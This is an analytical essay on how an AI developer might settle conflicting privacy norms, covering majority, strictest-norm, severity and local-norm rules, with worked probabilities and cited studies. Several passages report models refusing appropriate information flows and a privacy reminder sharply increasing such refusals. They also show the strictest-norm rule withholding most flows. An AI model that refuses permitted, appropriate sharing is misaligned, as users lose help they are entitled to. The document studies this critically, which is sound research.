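Combining human labels requires a rule, so a developer can adopt any of these without discussing them. Suppose eight raters judge whether an assistant may tell a cousin what the neighbour earns. If five say yes and three say no, the developer has to turn those answers into a target for the model.

| Method of combining the labels | Target | What the model learns |
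|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | Share |
| Average | 0.625 | The flow is 62.5% acceptable |
| Unanimity | 0 | Withhold |

Averaging only postpones the choice between the two rules, because someone must still decide how acceptable a flow has to be before the assistant shares the information. A threshold of 0.5 gives the majority rule, while a threshold of 0.9 comes close to requiring unanimity and makes the assistant withhold the figure.

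The choice can also be implicit in the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Suppose the developer keeps all eight labels, five yes and three no, codes them as 1 and 0, and trains the model to output a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the formula adds up the absolute errors, the total is 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 5 − 2*p*. That is lowest at *p* = 1, so the model learns the majority's answer and its output doesn't reflect the three dissenting labels. If the formula adds up the squared errors, the total is lowest at *p* = 0.625, the average of the labels. The difference is between median and mean, as in the notice-period example, but here an engineer may have chosen between them for purely technical reasons.

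The strictness of a unanimity rule also depends on a choice that is easy to overlook, the number of raters. Adding raters makes the rule stricter even if nobody's norm changes. If 90% of the population accepts a flow and eight raters are drawn at random, all eight will accept it with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the developer would label the flow forbidden more often than not. With 20 raters, the chance of unanimous acceptance falls to about 12%. A majority vote among eight would approve the flow more than 99% of the time. The form-filling study's unanimity rule would likewise have become stricter with a larger panel.

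Models increasingly write the labels. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested office assistants on 125 simulated tasks that required them to pass on "essential" items and hold back "sensitive" ones. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the items with an intended label for each, then classified them again without seeing the label. If the second label differed from the first or was "ambiguous", the system rewrote the item and tried again. Human annotators later agreed with 82.5–95.0% of the labels.

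This makes the test cleaner, and the agreement is fairly high. But the rewriting removes items on which the model gave inconsistent answers, and communities would likely disagree on many of those too. The remaining items are mostly easy cases labelled according to one model's norms. Fu and colleagues built the set for testing, but a developer who trained on it, or used it to choose between models, would adopt GPT-5.2's judgments about office privacy without any vote.

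### Counting people, communities, users or data subjects

Majority rule requires choosing a population, and that choice can change the result. A developer might give each person one vote, or give each community one vote so that large countries don't decide everything. With the same three communities, the two methods agree on some questions and disagree on another.

| Question | People who say yes | Communities that say yes |
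|---|---|---|
| May the assistant give the figure without telling the neighbour? | 25 of 100 million | 1 of 3 |
| May it give the figure if it tells the neighbour? | 85 of 100 million | 2 of 3 |
| Does telling the neighbour make the difference? | 60 of 100 million | 1 of 3 |

Most people answer yes to the last question, but most communities answer no. The 25 million say no because they would allow the flow anyway, and the 15 million because they would forbid it anyway. A developer deciding whether to build a way of notifying neighbours would therefore build it if they counted people, but not if they counted communities.

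The communities' majority answers are also inconsistent with one another. Two of the three communities hold that the assistant may not share without notice, two that it may share with notice, and two that notice makes no difference. Each community is consistent, but a different pair forms the majority on each question. Counting people instead of communities avoids the problem here because the 60 million are a majority by themselves, but it would not if the three communities were similar in size.

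Counting communities also makes the result depend on where the developer draws the boundaries. If the developer counts the 15 million as three religious communities of 5 million each, three of the five communities forbid the flow even with notice. The result switches from allowing the figure to withholding it, although nobody has changed their mind.

Counting users can also give a different result from counting data subjects. Suppose the assistant has 20 million users among the 25 million people who set no conditions, 10 million among the 60 million, and 2 million among the 15 million. Then 20 million of its 32 million users would let it give out the figure without notice. But 75 million of the 100 million people reject that flow, and any of them can be a data subject, whether or not they have used the assistant. A developer who relies on feedback buttons and usage records gets data only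 from users, so it may count users instead of data subjects without having decided to.

Stone's principle that authority belongs to those whose rights are at stake favours counting data subjects. But users also have something at stake, because they are the ones who go without an answer. The rule could therefore require a majority in both groups. "With notice" has one, with 30 of 32 million users and 85 of 100 million possible data subjects. Counting possible data subjects is only an approximation, because users ask about some people more often than others. If most questions about income concern people in financial trouble, those people's views should count for more than their share of the population.

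### Whether a majority view is a norm

Even a survey of the right population is open to the objection that counting opinions measures the wrong thing. *Position* reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models and concluded that all of them used a substitute for privacy norms. None had carried out the theory's test of legitimacy. *Position* argues that surveys are a starting point for investigating norms but cannot establish what the norms are.

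One of its examples is the American requirement that doctors report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may consider this an inappropriate breach of confidence, and a survey could find that most of them oppose it. The reporting is still legitimate because it serves public health, which is one of the purposes of medicine.

Majority norms can also be too permissive. *Position* quotes Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal majority expectations and reasonable compromises, but also the "oppressive victories of some interests over others". If a dominant group has long been free to discuss the private lives of a minority, most people will report that such talk is normal. A model trained on their answers would then apply that norm in every conversation, including in communities where the dominant group never imposed it.

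Nissenbaum instead proposes a test with three layers. An evaluator asks whose interests an information flow serves and harms, then how it affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and finally whether it supports the purposes of its context. The last layer matters for medical records because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. *Position* suggests that agreeing on norms may require deliberation among researchers, government representatives and industry professionals.

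The majoritarian can accept much of this objection and still defend the majority default, because the objection applies equally to the strictest norm. That norm may also exist because one group once prevailed over another, as a norm of silence about family violence does. Disease reporting is an even harder case for the strictest-norm rule, since a single objecting community would stop it. And if no norm deserves obedience until it passes an evaluation, a norm's strictness is no reason to favor it beforehand.

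*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 article by the law professor Diamantis, predicts that corporations would systematically win if courts adopted the theory. Its many parameters and its appeal to social purposes leave room for argument, and companies can pay for better arguments than individuals can. A search engine company, for example, could claim that sharing people's search histories serves the purpose of research. The prediction is about courts, and the article offers no alternative theory, but it also gives a reason to distrust an AI developer's evaluation of its own privacy default. A published count of what people accept is cruder than an evaluation, but outsiders can check it more easily.

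Diamantis does not support the majoritarian position in general. He also cites earlier critics, Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that any analysis based on norms can miss the particular privacy needs of vulnerable groups. A majoritarian might reduce the problem by asking raters what standard they think people generally hold, as the form-filling study did, rather than what they would personally like. Raters can also answer as the person under discussion instead of the person asking.

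Such questions make a developer less likely to mistake convenience for a norm, but they don't help people like the person who has quietly left the town's religion. His neighbours may report their shared standard accurately, but most have never had to imagine how exposure would harm him. Nissenbaum treats an established norm as a presumption that evidence can defeat, and the majoritarian can do the same by letting serious harm to a few people override majority acceptance. The default would then depend on both how many people accept a disclosure and how much harm it could do.

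## Rules that vary with severity, place or the person asking

A majority-norm rule that makes an exception for serious harm already varies with severity. A rule could also vary with place and the person asking. The same income figure is public in Norway and private in the United States, and a woman claiming child support needs it more than a curious cousin does. A developer could therefore be strict only where a breach would do serious harm, follow local norms, or have the assistant find out more before it decides. The developer could also let the model weigh each case without a fixed rule.

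### Strict only where a breach would do serious harm

A severity rule gives a veto to people whom a flow of information would seriously harm, and leaves everything else to the majority. This answers the main complaint against each of the simpler rules. A man who has quietly left his town's religion keeps his protection, and 15 thousand people who find it vulgar to discuss a neighbour's car can no longer stop 100 million others from doing so.

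No one appears to have tested such a rule on communities. The closest worked example comes from earlier research on social media, in which Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, designed a program to settle disputes over items that involve several people, such as a group photo. One friend uploads the photo, the others appear in it, and they disagree about who may see it. The program follows three principles, in this order:

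1. Do not share the item if sharing would be detrimental to anyone involved.
2. Otherwise, share it if sharing is important to anyone involved.
3. Otherwise, do what the majority prefers.

Under these principles, the majority decides only when nobody has a strong preference. If ten people would mildly prefer to keep a photo to themselves and one person cares about sharing it, the photo can be shared. A developer who was strict about serious harm but otherwise followed the majority would leave out the middle principle. That would hurt the woman claiming child support if most people mildly disapproved of her looking up her former husband's income.

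To find out who minds, the program estimates each person's willingness to give way about a particular viewer. It uses a scale of closeness from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friend):

*W* = ½ × [(5 − *I*)/(5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*)/(5 + *S*)]

*S* is the sensitivity of the photo, which the program infers from how close a friend must be for the person to let them see it. *I* is the importance of this viewer, measured as the gap between that threshold and the viewer's actual closeness. *W* runs from 0 to 1, and the program treats any value up to 0.5 as unwilling.

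In Such and Criado's example, Alice and Bob both appear in a photo. Bob would show it to Eve and Frank, but Alice would show it to neither. Alice's threshold is 2, so *S* = 2. Eve's closeness to her is 1, which makes *I* = 1 and *W* about 0.55, so the program predicts that Alice will give way. Bob won't, because Eve is his best friend, so Eve sees the photo. Frank is a stranger to Alice, which makes *I* = 2 and *W* about 0.43. Alice therefore holds firm and Bob, who barely knows Frank, gives way, so Frank does not see the photo. A simple veto would have hidden it from both Eve and Frank. The program would also have hidden the photo if Alice and Bob had both held firm.

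Such and Criado compared the program with the choices of 50 people recruited by email. In each of ten scenarios, participants imagined being a particular person in a photo and chose who could see it. They then learned that at least one other person in the photo disagreed about a certain viewer, and said whether they would give way. The adaptive program matched their answers most often, followed by veto voting, where one objection blocks sharing, and then majority voting. Letting the uploader decide, as most social networks did at the time, came last.

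The veto came second, which gives some support to strict rules. Participants often gave up sharing when it could harm someone else, and the program predicted that this reason would apply in 111 of the 500 scenarios. The veto did worse than the program because it also blocked photos that the objector would have agreed to share, such as a picture of friends in front of a monument. The uploader's last place is a difficulty for the view that a user's request should settle the matter, since a user who asks about a neighbour is in much the same position as the uploader.

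But agreement among friends is weak evidence about communities. Friends will see each other again, so giving way earns goodwill, while a stranger who asks about the neighbour gains nothing by holding back. The participants were also imagining the photos, and what people concede out of politeness may differ from what they think is right. Most importantly, each person in a photo speaks for themselves, whereas a community of 15 million has no single willingness to give way, because disclosure would ruin some members and others wouldn't care.

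The formula also infers harm from how strict someone's settings are instead of measuring it directly, a weakness that would matter more between communities. For a person who would hide the photo from everybody, *S* = 5 and the second fraction is zero, so *W* cannot exceed 0.5 for any viewer. The program therefore always treats that person as unwilling, and their preference always prevails. If a developer applied the same reasoning to communities, any norm that forbids a flow outright would count as proof that the flow is harmful, and the severity rule would turn back into the strictest-norm rule.

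A severity rule needs evidence of harm that doesn't come from the norm itself, such as records of dismissals, violence or prosecutions. The severity of the harm can also differ between places. Revealing someone's income is dangerous where kidnappers choose victims by wealth, but mostly embarrassing elsewhere. The developer must also decide how serious a harm has to be to justify a veto, which depends on how bad a breach is compared with an unhelpful answer.

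### Following local norms

If harm and custom both vary by place, the obvious rule is to follow local norms. This fits contextual integrity, which locates norms in particular societies, and it avoids a worldwide compromise that hardly anyone holds. It is hard to think of a better rule when everyone concerned lives in the same town. For example, an assistant in an Oslo newsroom should treat Norway's tax lists as Norwegians do.

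The user, the data subject and the recipient may live in three different countries. The developer then needs a rule for choosing which country's norms to apply, and each choice has a drawback.

The user's location is the easiest to find out, but applying the norms of that location would make the neighbour's privacy depend on who asks. Anyone in a permissive country could look him up and pass the figure on, so in practice everyone would have only the protection of the most permissive country with users in it. Users in strict countries, meanwhile, could not learn things about Norwegians that Norwegians regard as public.

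The data subject has the most at stake, so his norms are a more natural choice. However, the model often has only his name, and even his address may not show which norms he expects. A Norwegian who has lived in Texas for twenty years could reasonably expect either country's norms to apply.

The recipient's location affects the consequences of a disclosure, because gossip does most damage among people who know the person it is about. In many conversations, though, the recipient is the user. Another option is to keep the conditions under which the information first became available. The neighbour would then be notified when the Norwegian figure was disclosed, wherever the user lived. This works for official records, but not for something the user heard from a cousin.

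The developer could also combine the three people's norms, but would then have to choose between a strict rule and a majority rule for that smaller group. Suppose the user, the neighbour and the recipient are each drawn at random from the 100 million people in the earlier example. Suppose also that the neighbour would receive notice, so only the 15 million object. The table compares four ways of deciding.

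| Whose norm decides | Requests the assistant withholds | Objecting neighbours whose norm it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | 15% | 85% |
| The neighbour's | 15% | 0% |
| The majority of the three | 6% | 72% |
| The strictest of the three | 39% | 0% |

Following the neighbour's norm looks best by some distance. It overrides no objecting neighbour, and it withholds far less often than the strictest norm of the three. But it is useful only if the model knows which community the neighbour belongs to. The strictest of the three has the same problem, since the neighbour's norm is one of those it compares. (People mostly ask about others who live near them, so in reality the three would agree more often than the table assumes.)

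At least one developer has addressed the question for laws, though not for customs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to operate within applicable law and adds that this may depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". The examples don't include the data subject's jurisdiction, but the wording leaves room for it.

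### Asking before deciding

Some apparent conflicts between norms may be due to missing context. If it were clear that the neighbour had agreed, or that the user wanted the figure for a court form, fewer communities might object. An assistant that obtained such details first would less often need a rule for handling disagreement.

In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) studied how much the missing facts matter. The Google team started with PrivacyLens, the test set that Goel and colleagues used, and ConfAIde, a similar set of 270 scenarios. A model that refuses everything scores well on both, so for each scenario the team added a counterpart in which sharing was appropriate.

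Three models, all since superseded, then judged whether sharing was acceptable. One prompt was neutral, and another also asked the model to consider privacy norms. The table shows the results for the PrivacyLens scenarios. Precision is the percentage of approved flows that were appropriate, so it falls when a model leaks. Recall is the percentage of appropriate flows that the model approved, so it falls when a model withholds too much.

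| Model | Precision, neutral | Precision, with privacy reminder | Recall, neutral | Recall, with privacy reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6 | 93.2 | 75.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.2 | 95.6 | 62.7 | 43.8 |

Even with the neutral prompt, the models rejected between a quarter and nearly two-fifths of the appropriate flows. The reminder reduced leakage a little but made the models reject many more appropriate flows. Yi and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the models to share as much as privacy allowed. This was meant to raise recall, but lowered it in four of six comparisons.

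The team examined the models' explanations and found that many errors came from guesses about facts missing from the scenario. In one case, an insurance agent replies to a coworker's direct message with clients' "insurance information". The correct label was to withhold, but Gemini approved, assuming that the company had its usual security protocols in place. The scenario doesn't specify those protocols, or whether the information is a policy limit or a social security number.

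Two researchers sorted these guesses into nine kinds. In a sample of 120 PrivacyLens cases, the models most often guessed whether the information was sensitive (79 cases) and whether the channel was suitable (49). They also guessed whether sharing was standard practice (29) and whether the data subject had consented (23).

The team then used a language model to add the missing facts to the scenarios. Precision rose by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%, and the results depended less on the prompt's wording. Facts about consent helped most, while irrelevant details, such as the sender being a mid-level manager at a startup, helped very little. An assistant may therefore gain less from asking a general question such as "Can you tell me more?" than from asking whether the neighbour has agreed.

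However, no user answered any questions in this experiment. The language model wrote the new facts to fit the correct answer, so the gains show the benefit of true and relevant information, and asking real people would probably help less. The added facts may also have worked partly as hints, since adding a single kind of fact improved results across all the scenarios, even though the researchers had found most kinds of guess in only a few of them.

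The experiment also assumed that nobody was trying to deceive the model. This is reasonable for an agent protecting its own user's information, since the user wants it to get the answer right. But when a user asks about a neighbour, the person answering the assistant's question also wants the figure, and so may have a reason to lie.

A question can still be worth asking when some people lie. Suppose 100 users want their neighbours' incomes, 60 of them have the neighbour's agreement, and half of the other 40 would falsely claim to have it. If the assistant asks and believes every answer, it makes 20 wrongful disclosures and no needless refusals. Always sharing would produce 40 wrongful disclosures, and always withholding would produce 60 needless refusals. Apart from the inconvenience of answering, asking is better than always sharing, and it is better than always withholding if a wrongful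 disclosure is less than three times as bad as a needless refusal. If all 40 would lie, asking leads to the same 40 wrongful disclosures as always sharing.

In its guidance on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells models never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should do the geometry without asking whether the person plans to build one. OpenAI's guidance on political persuasion suggests a likely reason: people could get round a ban on targeting individuals by pretending to be the target. For the same reason, an assistant would be discouraged from asking why a user wants the neighbour's income, because a bad actor can easily invent a good reason. This objection doesn't apply to questions whose answers the assistant can check.

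An assistant might also need to ask fewer questions if it learned one person's preferences over time. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) takes this approach to predict an individual user's privacy concerns, but the assistant would not learn from such a profile what the neighbour wants.

### Weighing each case

Severity, location and the answers to questions can all matter at once, and a developer can't write a rule for every combination. It could instead train the model to weigh them as a sensible person would. Anthropic makes the general case for this in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. It argues that rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and that following them rigidly can produce poor results where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic prefers good judgment with a small number of firm rules. It does not want helpfulness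 of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind, and the strictest-norm rule comes close to requiring a model to refuse if in doubt.

Anthropic also worries about what a model might learn from a narrow rule. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when that was bad for the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Something similar could happen to a model that has to withhold an income figure from a user whose neighbour would gladly have shared it. The office-assistant experiments by Goel and colleagues make this kind of spillover plausible, although the narrow training in those experiments mostly made models too permissive.

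Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and transparent than rules, and harder to evaluate. These are serious drawbacks for privacy. The neighbour can't know in advance what an assistant will tell a stranger about him, and a regulator has no clear standard to check the answer against. The judgments can also be unstable. Yi and colleagues found that adding the reminder about privacy norms cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall on the ConfAIde scenarios from 75.2% to 33.0%. Newer models may be steadier, but a result that depends so heavily on one sentence doesn't seem like a careful weighing of interests.

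According to Anthropic, firm rules make most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Some requests for personal information meet all three conditions. Suppose a violent man asks for his ex-wife's new address. Nobody could undo the disclosure, the model's answer may depend on how he words the request, and he has an incentive to lie about her consent. So Anthropic's criteria seem to support a firm rule in much the same cases where a severity rule would be strict.

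OpenAI tells its models to decline requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even if those details are already on the web. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the *Model Spec*, so neither developers nor users can override it. That makes it a prohibition rather than a default, but what it prohibits depends partly on context. A model may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. It may list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, but it may not collect the home addresses of a company's employees.

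Material that users supply themselves is an exception. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model may extract the names and phone numbers, because the user already has them and reformatting them adds very little risk. For the same reason, the model could presumably summarise the neighbour's tax entry if a user pasted it in.

The rule is less clear for a user who has only the neighbour's name. The model may not give the neighbour's income just because it is available online, but a Norwegian could argue that income on a public list isn't private in the first place. OpenAI doesn't specify whose norms determine what counts as private. Its worked examples involve Toronto, Plano and Chicago, and concern information such as personal phone numbers and credit card details, on which most communities would probably agree.

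Other parts of the *Model Spec* favour withholding information. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, adapting a model to a country must never override a root rule, except to comply with the law. A country's customs could therefore affect what counts as private but not suspend the rule. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which would normally mean withholding the requested information.

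These provisions come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have adopted a strictest-norm or majority-norm rule by name.

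## Can norms be ranked from strict to permissive?

The strictest-norm rule and the median-norm rule both assume that norms can be ranked by strictness. Community A is stricter than community B if B allows everything that A allows, and something more. Norms about the neighbour's income are unusually easy to rank this way, because each community allows whatever the stricter ones allow. If two communities each allow a flow that the other forbids, neither is stricter, and a developer who looks for the strictest norm overall won't find one.

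### Suspects, the dead and the sick

Norms about naming criminal suspects can almost be ranked from strict to permissive. American police forces commonly release the names of adults they arrest, and newspapers print them. Swedish newspapers usually leave out an ordinary suspect's name, although anyone can ask the court for the judgment that contains it. German newspapers also tend to withhold names, and German courts usually remove them from the judgments they publish. If a user asks who was arrested for a local fire, an assistant could answer under the American norm, refer the user to the court under the Swedish one, and say nothing under the German one. But publishing arrests also makes it harder for police to hold someone secretly, so the most permissive norm may be the most protective for a person in custody.

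In some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name of someone who has died, and often photographs and recordings as well, during a period of mourning. Its length varies by community, and the family usually has a say in when it ends. Relatives can still discuss much of the person's life by using another name. Another community might say the name freely but never mention how the person died. Each norm is stricter than the other on one point. At many war memorials, mourners read the names of the dead aloud, and leaving one out would be an insult.

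Telling relatives a diagnosis is the hardest of these cases, for example when a hospital uses an assistant to write to patients and their families. In the United States and much of northern Europe, doctors tell the patient and ask permission before telling the family. In parts of East Asia and southern Europe, relatives have traditionally expected to hear about a cancer diagnosis first and decide how much to tell the patient, although practice has been changing.

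| Flow | Patient-first norm | Family-first norm | Strictest norm for each flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient | Required | Forbidden until the family agrees | Withhold |
| Tell the relatives without asking the patient | Forbidden | Required | Withhold |

Neither norm is stricter, because they protect different people from different news. An assistant that followed the strictest answer in each row would tell nobody that the patient has cancer.

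### When withholding breaks a norm

The strictest-norm rule is attractive partly because withholding information seems safe. Withholding breaks no norm if every community either forbids a flow or leaves it optional, but it does break one if a community requires the flow. For example, the law requires doctors to report certain diseases and teachers to report suspected abuse.

A supporter of strictness can reply that such duties bind particular senders. Norwegian law requires the tax administration to publish the tax lists, but it doesn't require a chatbot to repeat them. This reply is good when an assistant is chatting with a curious stranger, but weaker when the assistant works for the sender who has the duty, for example by drafting a clinic's disease reports or a police force's arrest log.

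Most privacy tests don't cover required disclosure. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ConfAIde scenarios, is a limited exception. Its last part has 20 invented meetings. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party or a health problem, and mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and a model has to summarise the meeting for all attendees. Revealing the secret and omitting the deadline both count as errors. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, revealed the secret in 39% of summaries and left out the public fact in 10%. When it wrote a personal to-do list for the colleague, it revealed the secret less often (29%) but omitted the public fact 76% of the time.

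The scores are old, and the public facts were deadlines, budgets, dinner venues and retreat dates, so nobody had a duty to disclose anything personal. The scoring method is still useful because a model that reveals nothing gets no credit for caution.

A majority rule can also fail to give an answer when some people consider a flow required. If 40% of people forbid a flow, 35% require it and 25% consider it optional, no answer has a majority. The median is "optional", which leaves the decision to the assistant.

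### A composite norm that nobody holds

A defender of strictness could compare communities one information flow at a time instead of ranking whole communities. Imagine that a coastal community lets anyone learn a neighbour's income but keeps illness between patient and doctor. In an inland community, income is private, but neighbours pass on news of an illness so that people can help. A model that takes the strictest norm for each flow would follow the coastal rule on illness and the inland rule on income. It would therefore withhold both, which neither community does.

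In general, if *P*₁ is the set of flows that the first community allows, *P*₂ the set that the second allows, and so on, the rule permits only the flows in every set:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

Adding a community can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. The result often matches none of the original sets.

Majority rule can also produce a composite that no community accepts. Suppose a third community, in the mountains, forbids only talk of religion, which the other two allow. Health, income and religion are then each forbidden by one community and allowed by two, so majority rule allows all three. Unlike the strictest-norm composite, this one does not tend to become more restrictive as the developer counts more communities.

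The defence of the strict composite is that it breaks nobody's prohibition. But a community's norms may depend on one another. Inland neighbours may accept talk about their illnesses because it brings them help. A model that withheld news of illness as well as information about money would respect their norm about money but deprive them of that help.

The composite can be much more restrictive than any single community. Suppose there are 50 communities, and each independently forbids a given flow with probability 5%. The probability that all 50 allow it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At least one community would therefore forbid about 92% of flows, and the model would withhold them all, even though each community allows 95% of flows. If each community forbade only 1.4% of flows, the model would still withhold about half.

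With equal-sized communities, the majority rule would forbid the flow only if at least 26 of the 50 communities did, which practically never happens when the expected number is 2.5.

The strictest-norm rule does worse when some communities require a flow that others forbid. If each of 50 communities independently forbids a flow with probability 5%, requires it with probability 5% and otherwise leaves it optional, the chance that at least one forbids it and at least one requires it is 1 − 2(0.95⁵⁰) + 0.90⁵⁰, or about 85%. For those flows, both sharing and withholding the information break some community's norm.

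Real communities share religions, legal traditions and some basic human concerns, so their prohibitions are correlated. This lowers the 92%, because the prohibitions overlap more than they would if communities were independent. In each row of the table, a community forbids 5% of flows on average.

| How the 50 communities' norms are related | Withheld under the strictest-norm rule | Withheld under the majority rule |
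|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92% | Practically none |
| Ten blocs of five, with identical norms inside each bloc | 40% | Practically none |
| One flow in ten is contested (each community forbids it with probability 41%); the rest are nearly uncontested (1%) | 46% | About 1% |
| All 50 share the same norms | 5% | 5% |

The row with contested flows is probably the most realistic. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' account of a large survey of everyday conduct, describes extraordinary agreement about which behaviour is appropriate where. Behaviour that people in rural Bangladesh considered inappropriate was typically considered inappropriate in urban Australia too. If privacy norms are similar, the 92% figure is far too high. But withholding nearly half of all flows would still be a lot when each community objects to only one in twenty.

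### How far countries differ

*Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (Li, Kobsa and colleagues, 2017), a study of how context changes privacy judgments across countries, suggests that people do not rank data flows in the same order. The team surveyed 9,625 internet users, about 1,200 each in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote 192 scenarios in which an organisation collects personal data, varying the kind of data, the collector, the purpose and the benefit. Each participant judged whether six scenarios were acceptable.

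The table shows how a change in the scenario altered the odds that someone would accept it (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of refusal).

| Change in the scenario | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The collector is a service the person pays for, instead of a free one | +22% | −2% |
| The collector is the government, instead of a free service | −2% | +24% |
| The person sends their location and contacts from a computer, instead of a phone | +24% | −11% |
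| Someone photographs the person in public, instead of at home | +39% | +17% |
| Someone photographs the person at work, instead of at home | +35% | +49% |

Americans found a photograph taken in public slightly more acceptable than one taken at work, while Chinese participants clearly preferred the one taken at work. Purpose mattered everywhere, but to different degrees. Compared with using data as the person had agreed, using it to make decisions autonomously cut the odds of acceptance by 89% in the United States and 51% in China.

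These results show that a developer can't take one country's order of sensitive flows and shift it up or down to get another's, but they don't prove that the two countries can't be ranked. The numbers are changes from each country's own starting point, so a country that started low enough could remain stricter on every flow. They also come from a statistical model that predicts each country's response from its score for individualism, a published index of how far people look after only themselves and their close family, so they don't capture whatever else is particular to the country. Finally, participants judged what was acceptable to them, so their answers reflect preferences, which are only a proxy for norms.

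Norms about gossip are further evidence against a single scale, because a society that is restrained about punishing people may still be relaxed about discussing them. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson) found that people consider gossip a more appropriate response to bad behaviour in societies where they consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate.

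More recent studies have used vignettes, short invented scenarios whose details the researcher changes one at a time. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, used them in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, which differ in individualism. In the scenarios, universities, an internet company's researchers or public agencies used health, location, energy or social media data. The study had 1,682 participants, according to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), a record of a research symposium. Germans were markedly reluctant under certain conditions of use, while British participants were mostly negative because they wanted more control over their data. The sample came from an online panel and probably over-represents people who are comfortable with technology. Vitak (2023) compared Americans and the Dutch and also found some national differences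 and some shared concerns.

Knowing someone's country helps little in predicting what that person will accept. Li and colleagues predicted individual answers from demographics, attitudes and the scenario's details with 76.2% accuracy. Adding the person's country raised accuracy to 76.4%, and adding six measures of national culture instead raised it to 76.8%.

### How far people in one country differ

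People in the same country can disagree widely about the same message. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues showed 94 people in the United States replies that GPT-5 had written for 90 PrivacyLens scenarios (*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, ACL conference on computational linguistics, July 2026). At least five people rated each reply for helpfulness and privacy.

Participants said the reply mostly or completely complied with privacy norms in 78% of evaluations, but they often disagreed about individual cases. In 30% of scenarios, at least two people chose opposite ends of the five-point scale when rating whether a reply respected privacy norms. This happened in only 11% of scenarios when they rated whether it respected their own preferences. Asking about norms instead of personal preferences did not reveal a shared standard.

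One reply, a message to a childcare support network, included the children's names. Three raters considered this a breach, while two thought the names were relevant to the request. If these five people were a community, one changed vote would reverse its majority norm.

A standard measure of such agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Across all the questions, Wu and colleagues found an alpha of 0.36, well below 0.67, their minimum for moderate agreement.

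Low agreement is not new. For the ConfAIde scenarios in 2023, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked five online workers about each item.

| What the workers judged | Alpha | Pairs of workers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive a type of information is | 0.23 | 70.7% |
| Whether a briefly described flow meets expectations | 0.19 | 76.9% |
| Whether the same flow meets expectations when told as a story | 0.34 | 74.6% |
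| Whether to reveal someone's secret in a reply | 0.07 | 90.8% |

The 0.07 reflects nearly uniform answers rather than fierce dispute. Hardly anyone wanted to reveal the secrets, and a majority favoured doing so in only 9 of 270 scenarios. When nearly all answers are the same, chance alone produces about 90% agreement, so the observed 90.8% gives a score close to zero. The other rows are better evidence of real disagreement, but the average answers to the sensitivity and flow questions still correlated at 0.85 with those in an earlier legal study. A group's average can therefore be stable while its members disagree.

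This creates a problem for the strictest-norm rule that isn't apparent from how the rule is usually stated. To find out whether a community forbids a flow, the developer has to combine the answers of members who disagree, most likely by majority vote. A majority then decides within each community, but any one community can veto the flow. Splitting a divided community in two could give its strict half a veto it didn't have before. If the developer instead lets any individual's objection block a flow, almost no flows will be allowed.

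### Whether models know the norms

Using models as judges would hide this disagreement. Wu and colleagues gave the same survey to five models, which agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.78. The models' average ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the participants' averages, at 0.24 to 0.68 depending on the model and the question. In one scenario, all five human raters flagged credit card details as sensitive, while Mistral's model identified no financial data. A developer who relied on such judges might conclude from their agreement that the strictest and majority rules nearly always give the same result.

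Borah and colleagues found a similar limit in their etiquette study. Models could match the majority's choice but not the spread of answers around it, for which the best correlation with humans was 0.24. This limits a rule that depends on the strictest minority more than one that depends on the majority.

The best evidence on differences between societies comes from the September 2026 comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, in which models had to predict each society's average ratings in a survey. In the survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 (inappropriate) to +2.5 (appropriate).

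| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured ones | Correlation with the measured pattern across societies | Average error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

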